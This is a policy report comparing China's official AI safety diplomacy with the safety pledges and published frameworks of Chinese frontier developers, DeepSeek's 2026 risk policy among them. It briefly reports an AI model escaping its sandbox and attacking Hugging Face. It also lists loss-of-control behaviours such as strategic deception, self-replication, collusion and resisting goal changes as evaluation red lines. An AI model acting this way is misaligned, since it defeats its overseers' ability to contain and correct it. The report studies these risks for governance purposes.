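# Chinese frontier AI developers' safety practices compared with Beijing's safety diplomacy

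## What Beijing says about AI safety and who builds China's frontier models

Since October 2023 the Chinese government has told other governments that artificial intelligence (AI) must stay safe and under human control. President Xi Jinping has told foreign leaders this, diplomats have written it into initiatives and action plans, and in 2026 it became a subject of talks with the United States. But companies build the technology, and the eight most relevant to this report are DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu, Moonshot, MiniMax, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu, whose models compete with those of American firms such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These companies may not change their practices even if officials are sincere, so the government's statements and the companies' conduct need separate evidence.

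### The developers and some basic terms

A frontier developer is a company whose general-purpose models are among the strongest in the world or close to them. Four Chinese frontier developers drew most of the attention in mid-2026. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues describe all four in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), written after they visited the World AI Conference (WAIC), China's main annual AI event, in Shanghai. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), an account of that spring's diplomacy, mentions DeepSeek's V4 model. The table is current as of mid-2026, but new model versions come out every few months.

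| Developer | What it is | Leading model, mid-2026 | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | AI company, partly state-owned | DeepSeek-V4 | Open, and the company intends to stay open |
| Alibaba | E-commerce and cloud group with its own model team, Qwen | Qwen family | Mixed: some models closed |
| Zhipu (also Z.ai) | Specialist AI company | GLM-5.2 | Open |
| Moonshot | AI start-up | Kimi K3 | Open |

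MiniMax is another specialist AI company. ByteDance (which developed TikTok), Tencent (which runs the messaging service WeChat) and Baidu (which runs a search engine) are large internet groups that also build models.

The last column of the table matters a great deal for safety. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and they contain everything the model has learned. A developer with open weights publishes them for anyone to download, run and modify, though it may keep the training data private. A closed model stays on servers that the developer or its partners control, and customers send requests to it.

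Developers train models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a nerve agent. The provider of a hosted model can also run guardrails, which are filters and monitors that catch bad requests and bad answers. Downloaded weights do not include these guardrails, and anyone who downloads the weights can retrain the model to refuse less. A jailbreak is an input designed to get help that the model was trained to refuse, for instance by presenting the request as fiction.

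Misuse is harm that a person does with a model, for example in a cyberattack or weapons work. Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system, and it can happen without an ill-intentioned user. Graylin and colleagues recount a small-scale example from the summer of 2026, when an OpenAI model escaped from its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it, and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Hugging Face used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 for its defence after an American proprietary model had refused requests for help. The open Chinese model was useful because no American provider controlled access to it, which is also why people worry about such models.

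### One word for safety and security

Chinese uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both "safety" and "security". The official bilingual text of Xi's speech at the 2026 conference, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), translates it as "security" in a question about algorithms that take part in decisions, "secure" in the phrase "secure and controllable", and "safety and security" in a passage on China's own policy. In that passage, the Chinese wording gives development and *anquan* equal weight, while the English says China lays "great emphasis" on safety and security in AI development, so foreign readers get a slightly stronger safety message than Chinese readers.

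*Anquan* also covers political order. In 2025 the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media, examined generative AI standards that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of online services, had released that March. The standards list 31 main risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values" such as undermining national unity. A key body in the drafting also helped write a set of sample test questions that treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. Ten of the 17 companies that had signed a safety pledge in December 2024 contributed to the standards.

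The researchers also asked three Chinese models, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. DeepSeek's and Zhipu's models named none and described the government as caring for ethnic cultures. Alibaba's named some and steered the user towards government-sponsored ones. One question put to three models is weak evidence. The order of the list of risks is better evidence, because a model needs the CAC's clearance before its public launch in China.

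Observers disagree about how much else the word now covers. The China Media Project was arguing partly against Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, who saw Chinese and foreign ideas of AI safety converging on catastrophic risks. A year later, Alvin Wang Graylin's contacts close to the regulators still described the working definition as security and information control. They paid little attention to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control was largely absent from the companies' priorities. Paul Triolo, who attended the same conference and writes in the same collection by Graylin and colleagues, found that thinking about safety had developed considerably in a year. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Triolo mostly describes research institutes and state-backed laboratories that evaluate models,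 while Graylin mostly describes regulators and commercial developers.

So an official who promises AI *anquan* has not necessarily promised anything about weapons or runaway systems, and a company can honour the promise by filtering political content. "Controllable" (*kekong*, 可控) is nearly as vague. It can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology, as Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies notes in a round of expert comment on Xi's speech in the *Forum* of DigiChina, a Stanford project. Narrower terms such as "human control", "loss of control" (*shikong*, 失控), "misuse" and "testing before release" are more informative.

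### The official texts, 2023 to 2026

Some of those narrower terms were there from the start, in the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) of China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. It calls on developers ("R&D entities") to make AI more explainable and predictable, ensure that it "always remains under human control", and build technology that others can review, monitor and trace. The ministry also wanted a testing system based on levels of risk, joint work against misuse by terrorists and organised criminals, and AI available to the public on open-source terms. Much of the rest concerns relations between states: equal rights to develop AI, respect for sovereignty, and opposition to "exclusive groups" and "unilateral coercive measures", the usual Chinese term for sanctions and export controls.

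The next major text, the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), came out at the Shanghai conference in July 2025 and was published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Most of its thirteen points are about development, including infrastructure, data, energy, industry, and training for poorer countries. Point ten, the one on safety, calls for timely risk assessment, a testing and evaluation system, shared information about threats, emergency response, and ways to trace the use of AI services to prevent misuse. Point five, on open source, includes technical safety guidelines for open-source communities. The plan mentions "controllability" but not human control, which Premier Li Qiang raised in his opening remarks.

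The wording had also changed since 2023, when developers had a duty. Most sentences in the 2025 plan begin with "we need to", and it describes companies as partners whom governments encourage to talk to each other and help write standards. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter from a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, complained that the plan was issued under the conference's banner rather than directly by the central government, and that nobody had publicly identified an agency to carry it out.

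Xi's speech of 17 July 2026, his first keynote at the conference, carried far more authority. He asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to prevent malicious use and to keep AI "always under human control", and near the end he called for measures to "forestall loss of control". According to Arcesati, this was his first known mention of loss of control as a risk of AI in particular; in January he had raised it before the Politburo, the party's top leadership, in a discussion of future technologies in general. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, also in DigiChina, thought it significant too that safety was the second of Xi's four points, because it used to come at the end of leaders' remarks on AI. Xi also distinguished risks inherent in the technology from secondary ones that follow from it.

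Neither expert took the words at face value. Arcesati doubted that China's leaders worry the way foreign researchers do about alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. An essay in the party's main theory journal the day before had treated human control more broadly, as preserving human judgement and power. Lu left open whether the shift was strategic or opportunistic.

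The same speech also covered many subjects unrelated to risk. Xi encouraged open source, objected to stretching "national security" to cover AI, and promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years and a weather-warning system for 30 nations. On the same day, the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning ministry, and other departments issued a plan for international cooperation. The plan covers eight areas, and the Shanghai government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) highlights measures including data supply, computing power and open-source development.

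One day earlier, 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia, had founded the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with headquarters in Shanghai. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that its declared aim is AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair". SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) says that eight more countries soon joined and that the leadership and governance are still unsettled. The RCC, a grouping of communications authorities from the former Soviet region, lists WAICO's main functions as common technical standards, systems that work together, and support for open source. WAICO might one day write a testing standard that developers follow. For now, Graylin and colleagues see it as an infrastructure and training initiative for poorer countries,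 with no major Western democracy among its founders.

Two other channels are closer to the companies. One is a non-binding state framework on AI safety governance. The other is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of institutions that acts as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes.

### The talks with Washington

Chinese and American officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, the two countries' presidents affirmed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. No second round of talks followed once the new Trump administration took office. According to Fudan University, Xi and Donald Trump revived the talks at the Beijing summit of 13 to 15 May 2026, where they agreed to launch a dialogue between governments. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the purpose as a protocol of best practice so that "non-state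 actors don't get a hold of these models". Taken literally, that aim is incompatible with the release of open-weight models by DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot, since anyone can download them.

China and the US held their first AI dialogue in September, within existing trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi's state visit later that month, they agreed to hold another round in November and to set up a channel for AI-related incidents. China announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "artificial intelligence" in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), but the White House called it a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The White House also said both leaders had agreed on the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI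 safety channel* (2026).

On 10 November, Bessent added that the two governments would share testing methods and set up a direct alert channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In the fuller text published by ChinaTechNews.com (2026) under the same headline, Bessent specifies testing advanced models before their release. According to the same article, Trump had been reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he feared losing America's lead.

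When the presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi repeated that the two countries should guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports no session of the dialogue and no new commitment on AI. All of this binds governments at most. The incident channel is the part most likely to affect a company, because a government can pass on an alert about a model only if someone at the developer has told it what happened.

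### Statements that a company could keep or break

Following some of the lines in these texts would visibly change how a company behaves. The right-hand column below is inference, because the officials set no threshold, deadline or penalty for developers.

| Official statement | Where it appears | What would show it in a company |
|---|---|---|
| AI stays under human control | 2023 Initiative; Xi, July 2026; Xi to Trump, November 2026 | Tests of whether a model evades oversight or resists correction, with a stated response if it does |
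| Testing according to risk | 2023 Initiative; 2025 Action Plan | Tests for dangerous capabilities before release, with published results |
| Review and traceability | 2023 Initiative; 2025 Action Plan | Documentation that outsiders can check, and records of how people use a hosted model |
| Prevention of misuse | All three texts | Refusals and guardrails that hold up against jailbreaks |
| Early warning and emergency response | 2025 Action Plan; Xi, July 2026; the China–US channel | A working route for reporting serious incidents |
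| Openness | All three texts | Downloadable weights, with safety guidance for those who run them |

The lines on sovereignty, multilateralism, the role of the United Nations and the gap between rich and poor countries imply nothing comparable. Moonshot can neither comply with nor violate a call for "true multilateralism". In 2023 the ministry also asked suppliers of AI abroad to obey local law, and developers to protect personal data and avoid discrimination. A company can break those rules, but they would apply to an online shop as much as to a frontier model.

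A developer that publishes its weights does what Xi encourages, but it can then no longer monitor the copies, trace their users or switch them off. This makes the table's rows on control, traceability and misuse harder to satisfy. Openness is also a poor sign of Beijing's influence, because the companies have their own reasons for it. Laboratory heads told Graylin and colleagues that the government had not pressed them to close their models, and they attributed Alibaba's more closed approach to some models to business reasons. Reuters and the Financial Times reported in the same month that the authorities were considering limits on foreign access to the most capable Chinese models. Such limits would change the official message on openness.

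### Three senses in which a message can reach a company

In the weakest sense, Beijing's message has "reached" a developer when the company repeats the words, for example when it signs a pledge or its chief executive tells a conference that AI must remain under human control. This takes almost no effort and mainly shows that the company knows what officials like to hear.

In a stronger sense, the company changes its procedures. It might test whether each new model could help someone make biological weapons before releasing it, or give a safety team the power to delay a launch. Outsiders can look for evidence of such changes in dated documents and in test results they can reproduce, although a written procedure may never affect a decision.

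The strongest sense is that the company gives something up, for example by releasing a model late, withholding weights it would otherwise have published, turning away a customer, or spending scarce computing power on safety tests instead of training a better model. Graylin and colleagues report that foreign demand has become Chinese developers' main source of growth, so withholding a model from foreign users loses them sales where sales are rising fastest. Several of the researchers' contacts argued that American chip controls leave less computing power for testing and make corner-cutting more likely. Companies that want the chips have an interest in making this argument, but the trade-off between testing and training is real.

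If a developer adopts a new safety procedure after a speech by Xi, the cause could instead be foreign customers, American pressure or a frightening incident at a rival. Graylin and colleagues found that the companies generally treat safety as an obligation to comply with rules, and regard the existing rules as a burden. If so, what Xi tells foreign leaders will matter to developers mostly once regulators turn it into requirements. After the July speech, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China wrote in DigiChina that she expected regulators to require more testing of capabilities before release and to set stricter rules on what Chinese providers may release at all.

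## What the companies signed in 2024 and what would count as keeping it

All of the eight developers except Moonshot have signed at least one public pledge on AI safety. Britain and South Korea collected signatures for the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments) at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. In December 2024, the AI Industry Alliance of China (AIIA) launched the AI Safety Commitments (the Chinese industry commitments), with 17 signatories. Some of the promises are specific enough for outsiders to check.

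### Promises, laws and standards

A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company about its own conduct. Nobody can fine the company for breaking it, so the company mainly risks damage to its reputation. A law applies whether or not the company agrees, as with the CAC's clearance before launch. A standard is a technical specification, such as how to test a model, and it binds a company only when a law, a regulator or a customer requires it. A statement of principle, such as the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks that China signed in November 2023, sets out aims without giving any company a task.

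In China, industry pledges and regulation are not clearly separate. The industry ministry guides both AIIA and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the think tank that announced the Chinese pledge. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) notes that recommendations AIIA working groups made in 2019 and 2020 became the basis for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company may therefore treat the pledge as an early draft of regulation, which gives it a reason to prepare and a reason to sign whether or not it intends to change anything.

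### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* on 21 May 2024. According to the text archived by AGORA (2024), each promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. The text sets out the approach in eight numbered paragraphs.

Paragraphs I to IV contain the main commitments. Each company agrees to assess the risks of its frontier models before deployment and, where appropriate, before and during training (I). It agrees to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced, explain how it chose them and give specific examples (II). It also agrees to describe the safeguards that will keep risks below those thresholds, such as changes to a model's behaviour or tighter security for unreleased weights (III). Finally, it agrees to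 set out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold, and to continue work only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the limit (IV). In the extreme case, signatories promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The UK government featured this promise prominently in its press release and noted that a Chinese company had made it.

The remaining paragraphs cover continued investment in risk management (V), internal roles and resources (VI), public reporting (VII) and outsiders' role in checking the company (VIII). Under paragraph VII, a company may withhold information whose release would increase risk or give away commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. It should still share such details with trusted parties, including its home government. Zhipu could therefore give Chinese officials information that nobody else sees. The promise to publish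 a framework, made earlier in the text, has no such exception.

The commitments are weaker than they look. Each company chooses its own thresholds, so a lax one can comply by setting them high, and the text doesn't list severe risks that every framework must cover. The commitments also apply only to "frontier AI", meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a developer a few months behind the leaders could argue that none of its models qualify.

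Zhipu was the only Chinese company on the original list. MLex (2025) reported that MiniMax and 01.AI, a developer founded by the investor Kai-Fu Lee, joined on 7 February 2025, three days before the summit that was the deadline for their frameworks. The American companies Nvidia and Magic joined the same day, bringing the total to 20. Singer reports that the organisers had approached Chinese companies before the Seoul summit, and thinks that those absent from the list did not necessarily lack interest.

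### The Chinese industry commitments

The Chinese pledge dates from 24 December 2024, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). Its first signatories included most of the country's leading model developers.

| Developer | Seoul commitments | Chinese industry commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | May 2024 | December 2024 |
| MiniMax | February 2025 | December 2024 |
| 01.AI | February 2025 | December 2024 |
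| DeepSeek | No | December 2024 |
| Alibaba | No | December 2024 |
| Tencent | No | December 2024 |
| Baidu | No | December 2024 |
| ByteDance | No | December 2024, through its cloud business Volcano Engine |
| Moonshot | No | No |

The other nine were Huawei, Ant Group, SenseTime, iFlytek, Megvii, Fourth Paradigm, the security company 360, China Mobile and China Telecom's AI subsidiary. By July 2025 the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the equipment maker ZTE and the security companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin had also signed, bringing the total to 22.

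The English text in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) has six clauses. Under the first, a company names a leader responsible for AI safety, sets up a specialised team, defines "realistic safety risk baselines" and manages risk throughout development and deployment. It also takes "appropriate" safety measures for open-source projects. Under the second, the company's own specialists red-team the model before each release or update, attacking it to find weaknesses. For large models, the testing priorities are general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. The list doesn't include weapons or cyberattacks, so a company could plausibly claim to have kept this clause without testing for them.

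The third clause, on data, commits signatories to look for poisoning (deliberate tampering with training data), encrypt the data they handle in operation and restrict access to it. The fourth, on infrastructure, commits them to run regular penetration tests, in which specialists try to break into the company's systems, and to prepare an emergency response. Under the fifth, they agree to tell the public about a model's capabilities, limitations and risks, in model documentation or service agreements. In the sixth, they promise to research the safety of robots and agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own). Its reference to "uncontrollable elements" in such systems is the closest the pledge comes to mentioning loss of control.

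### The two texts side by side

Singer found the two pledges so similar, in places word for word, that he thought the Seoul text had directly inspired the Chinese one. He and Concordia AI both noted that the Chinese pledge lacks the central part of the Seoul commitments, which covers limits and what a company does when it reaches them. The tests in the table's last column are inferences, since neither text includes any.

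| Subject | Seoul commitments | Chinese industry commitments | A test for outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits | Thresholds for intolerable risk, with reasons and examples | "Realistic" baselines | Has the company published a limit so specific that two readers would agree on whether a model had crossed it? |
| Testing | Before deployment; during training where appropriate | Red-teaming before each release or update | Does each new model come with dated results for dangerous capabilities? |
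| Safeguards | Measures that keep risks below the thresholds | Processes for identifying and reducing risks | Do the safeguards hold when outsiders try jailbreaks? |
| Risk that stays too high | No development or deployment | Nothing | Has the company ever delayed, restricted or cancelled a release and said why? |
| Publication | A safety framework by February 2025 | Disclosure of safety measures, with no deadline | Can anyone download a dated document? |
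| Responsibility | Assigned roles and sufficient resources | A responsible leader and a specialised team | Who is the leader, and can that person stop a launch? |
| Outside checks | An account of how outsiders take part, if at all | "Oversight of all stakeholders", with no procedure | Has an independent evaluator published findings about the model? |
| Security | Protection of unreleased weights | Data protection, penetration tests, emergency response | Does the company report breaches and what it changed afterwards? |
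| Open source | Nothing specific | "Appropriate" safety measures | Do downloadable weights come with safety guidance and tests of how easily retraining removes refusals? |
| Research | Priority for research on risks to society | Safety of agents and robots, with shared findings | Has the company's own staff published such work? |

A Seoul threshold is the point at which a company has to reduce the risk or stop. A "baseline" is a minimum level of safety, and the company doesn't have to do anything if a model falls short of it. Under the Chinese wording, the baseline should be one that "fits actual needs" (符合实际需求), so a company can lower it when its needs change.

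Singer suggests that Beijing wanted AI to lift the economy and may have seen red lines as too restrictive, especially when it was trying to show that its earlier crackdown on technology companies was over. That is plausible, though no drafter has confirmed it. The Chinese text is better than the Seoul text on open source because it at least mentions the subject, which matters most for companies like DeepSeek and Zhipu that release their weights. The Seoul provision on protecting *unreleased* weights stops being useful once a company releases them.

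Anyone can see whether a framework exists, but the promise not to deploy is hard to check. A company that has released every model on schedule may have found no intolerable risk, or may never have looked for one. Outsiders can tell which only if the company publishes its thresholds and test results. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) similarly concludes, about a set of American pledges, that companies should disclose how they meet their promises in a form that others can verify.

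Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) also provides a scale for the Seoul commitments. It distinguishes signing them from publishing a framework, and publishing a framework from putting it into practice. The top grade, "substantially implemented", is based on companies' survey answers about themselves, so it depends partly on trusting those answers.

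### What the companies disclosed in July 2025

CAICT followed up on the Chinese pledge by asking signatories to report by 15 March 2025 on how they were carrying it out, including the structure of their safety teams and the datasets they used for safety evaluations. It also encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risk and pointed to OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks as references.

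The results appeared on a public website in July. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a research report on AI safety governance, reports that 18 companies disclosed 43 practices across the six clauses, including team structures, risk baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency procedures. At least four of the 22 signatories were therefore missing, and the report does not name the 18. Concordia AI read the website when it appeared and found brief summaries of common practices, too generic to reveal much about any single company.

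No one had checked the 43 practices either. CAICT's January 2026 report describes testing as something the industry could do in future to confirm that disclosures are true and that the measures work. The practices therefore show that many signatories answered a request from a ministry think tank, which is more than most voluntary pledges achieve, but not that any company tested a particular model for a particular danger.

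Examples elsewhere in the same report give some idea of what CAICT counts as good practice. For red lines and minimum requirements, it cites Alibaba, which has set compliance points on personal information, content, model safety and intellectual property. For limits on frontier risks, it cites OpenAI, which has set thresholds for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. If a Chinese developer had set comparable limits, CAICT would probably have mentioned it there.

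### Was there a second round?

On 26 July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, the head of CAICT and representatives of several research institutions presented a revised pledge. The bilingual text is in CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), where CnAISDA is the China AI Safety and Development Association. The first five clauses are essentially those of 2024. The sixth no longer mentions agents or robots, and now contains a promise to assess and prevent the misuse of AI in "high-risk scenarios", which it leaves undefined. A new seventh clause covers international cooperation. (Agents got a pledge of their own: Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* mentions agent safety commitments that AIIA led and 13 Chinese companies signed.)

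Commentators disagree about what this revision meant for the companies. In *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, published in AI Frontiers in October 2025, Elmgren, Singer and Guest called it a second round of commitments from which DeepSeek and other key players were "conspicuously absent". A critic replied online that this was highly misleading. According to the critic, the new text was only AIIA's plan for follow-up work, so naturally no company had signed it, and DeepSeek had been among those that disclosed their practices that same month.

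The published announcement mostly supports the critic. It lists no company signatories. Members of CnAISDA launched the text, and CnAISDA's founding members are universities, state-backed laboratories and government think tanks; none is a frontier developer. CAICT's report also counts the 22 signatories under the 2024 pledge and treats the 2025 text separately. Unless Elmgren and colleagues knew of an unpublished list, DeepSeek's absence is not evidence of its attitude to safety. "Work plan" is also slightly inaccurate, because the document is written as a pledge, in the first person plural. The next steps, disclosure and testing with the companies that had signed, appear in the surrounding announcement. But if no company signed the 2025 text, none has yet promised to do what its new misuse clause describes.

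The wording of the revised text also hints at its audience. The English version calls such commitments a foundation for "gaining the trust of the international community", while the Chinese refers only to the trust of society (社会信任). The original pledge has been useful abroad as well. In February 2026 the state-run China Daily said that the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, had highlighted the commitments by 17 Chinese companies.

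### The record by the end of 2025

Elmgren and colleagues wrote that compliance with the Seoul commitments was patchy around the world and that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled their promises. The easiest test in the table supports this. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published frontier safety policies in December 2025, none of them Chinese, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Its running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI among the signatories that had published no such policy.

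By December, twelve of the 17 signatories from outside China had published a framework, but none of the three from China had. France's Mistral, the American firm Inflection and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates had not published one either, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's document covered AI that runs on devices. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, had found in February that most of the original 16 signatories, including Meta and xAI, fell short on at least one part of the promise. MiniMax and 01.AI had signed three days before the deadline, but that was a weak excuse ten months later, and Zhipu had signed earlier.

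Later sections examine whether this judgement still held in December 2026, when DeepSeek, which had never signed the Seoul commitments, published its own policy.

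## Safety frameworks published by Chinese developers

On the evening of 3 December 2026, DeepSeek posted the 12-page *DeepSeek AI Systemic Risk Management Policy Summary* in the transparency centre of its website. It was gone by the next day, according to *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), an article by the Chinese news outlet 观察者网 that relied on copies saved by social media users. The article gave no reason for the removal, which could reflect anything from a small correction to second thoughts.

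### The four parts of a framework

A company safety framework is a developer's published policy for managing the risks of its models. It needs to state which risks the developer tests for, how it tests for them, what thresholds it sets and what it will do if a model reaches one.

A developer worried that its model could help someone make a biological weapon would include biological weapons among its risk domains. The threshold might be the point at which the model can guide a person with a biology degree through a step that normally takes an expert. Evaluations test whether the model has reached that point. The decision rule sets what the company does next, such as keeping the weights private until it has removed the capability.

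A safety framework is much weaker if it lacks tests, a threshold, or a rule for what the developer must do when a model crosses that threshold. A developer that tests without a threshold can treat almost any result as acceptable, and one that has a threshold but no rule can release a model even after announcing that it crossed the threshold. The Chinese industry commitments have neither a threshold nor a rule.

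### The framework from Shanghai

In July 2025, Concordia AI and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory gave Chinese developers a domestic template by releasing version 1.0 of their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. The framework is meant for any developer of general-purpose AI models, and Concordia AI called it China's first comprehensive framework for managing severe risks from such models. It covers how to identify, analyze, evaluate and reduce risks, as well as thresholds and governance.

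The thresholds are either red lines, which mark dangers a model must not reach, or early-warning indicators, which are set lower so that developers notice when a model is getting close. The laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, had presented the underlying idea in 2024 as the "45-degree law", under which safety should advance in proportion to capability. Zhou also suggested yellow lines as warnings and red lines as limits.

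Version 1.0 sets red lines for cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and persuasion and manipulation. The others concern AI systems escaping human control by conducting uncontrolled AI research, engaging in strategic deception, self-replicating or colluding. In a technical report published alongside the framework, researchers looked for evidence that any of 18 leading models had crossed these lines. The report matters because a red line has little practical effect if nobody can measure whether a model has crossed it.

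DeepSeek based its own red lines on version 2.0. According to Guancha (观察者网), they fall into five categories across four risk areas, and DeepSeek defines each risk by the deployment environment, the source of the threat and the capability that enables it. For example, a model that can find vulnerabilities in old software poses a much higher risk if a criminal gang uses it against a hospital that hasn't updated its systems in five years than if a teenager uses it against a target that updates every week.

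The laboratory and Concordia AI, which wrote the framework, are not commercial developers. The laboratory does research, and Concordia AI advises on safety and tests models, so neither loses customers when a red line delays a launch. The framework showed that Chinese institutions could write detailed limits, including limits on loss of control, but it provided no evidence of how companies behave until a company used it.

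### What DeepSeek undertook to do

DeepSeek begins with a growing body of research suggesting that frontier models may already have the potential to cause system-wide harm, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* (2026), a report from a technology news site. The company calls such dangers "systemic risks", a term that also appears in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. It names four domains:

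- Cyberattacks, meaning a model's ability to launch them on a large scale.
- Chemical and biological risks, where a model makes a weapon easier to design, develop, obtain, release, spread or use. Nuclear and radiological weapons are absent.
- Harmful manipulation of large populations, or of people whose decisions have major consequences, through persuasion or deception.
- Loss of control.

The definition of loss of control is broad, covering self-replication, self-improvement, deception, resistance to changes in the model's goals, power-seeking and the independent creation of other AI systems, according to a short Beijing News article, *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (赵, 2026). The Chinese industry commitments barely mentioned loss of control.

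DeepSeek requires separate approvals for offering a model through its hosted service and for releasing its weights, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). Every candidate for open release must also be tested in all four domains with the service's guardrails switched off, since downloaders will run it without them.

The evaluators ask what a model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available in that channel reduce the risk to an acceptable level. In *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, written for the business news outlet Yicai, 刘 (2026) explains that DeepSeek separates the first two questions because a model that can deceive people may not tend to do so. The risk also depends on the resources a model can use and the setting in which it runs.

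DeepSeek then places the model in one of three tiers. 程 (2026) gives the fullest account of the tiers in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, an article for a Chinese technology site.

| Tier | Capability in the domain | What DeepSeek requires before it releases the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier models that companies offer only through a controlled service | A red-line analysis, strict safeguards, tests without guardrails, consideration of a staged release, and approval by the ethics committee |
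| L3 | Equal to or above those frontier models | A red-line analysis with an internal record of a sufficient safety margin, and approval by the ethics committee |

At L2, DeepSeek prefers safeguards that keep working after release, such as filtering dangerous material out of the training data and training the model to refuse. For open releases, it also relies on licence terms that cover the listed harms, and it monitors news and research about models already in circulation. Licences and monitoring are weak safeguards, because a licence is unlikely to stop a criminal and thousands of people may have the model by the time a researcher reports a problem.

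For each harm it identifies, DeepSeek records how severe and likely it is, how uncertain the estimate is and why, and how much the model adds to the risk, both on its own and cumulatively. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the company doesn't release the model. It can pause, switch to another version or remove the dangerous capability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). The assessments continue after launch and start again at major version updates.

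An AI science and technology ethics committee oversees all this. It has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, drawn from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It can invite outside experts "when necessary", according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*.

DeepSeek also reportedly requires the teams that evaluate models to be independent of the teams that release them. This would be an important safeguard, but the only source is ChinaTechNews, which wrongly places the company's headquarters in Beijing instead of Hangzhou, so the claim deserves some caution. Even if the evaluators are independent, the committee that helps decide what happens to their findings includes people from the product and operations teams, who have an interest in the launch.

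DeepSeek promises to publish a model card, a document describing the model, with every general-purpose release. In the card, the company will state that it has assessed the model under this policy, name the risk domains it assessed, summarise the test results, including those from outside evaluators, and give its reasons for the release. Outsiders can easily check this promise by looking for the assessment statement in the next model card.

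### An invented model in the three tiers

In this hypothetical example, DeepSeek has trained a new model, Model A, and wants to publish its weights. The scores below are invented and run from 0 to 100, where a higher score means a more dangerous capability. A real assessment would combine many tests and much expert judgement.

| Domain | Model A | Strongest open-weight model | Frontier model | Tier |
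|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 84 | 70 | 82 | L3 |
| Chemical and biological risks | 41 | 55 | 76 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 63 | 60 | 79 | L2 |
| Loss of control | 48 | 52 | 71 | L1 |

DeepSeek sets a model's tier separately for each domain, as TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) confirms. Model A's weak biology score therefore does not offset its strong cyberattack score. If DeepSeek used an overall ranking, Model A would be in L1, because its average of 59 is slightly below the average of the open-weight scores in the table, and DeepSeek could publish it after an ordinary assessment.

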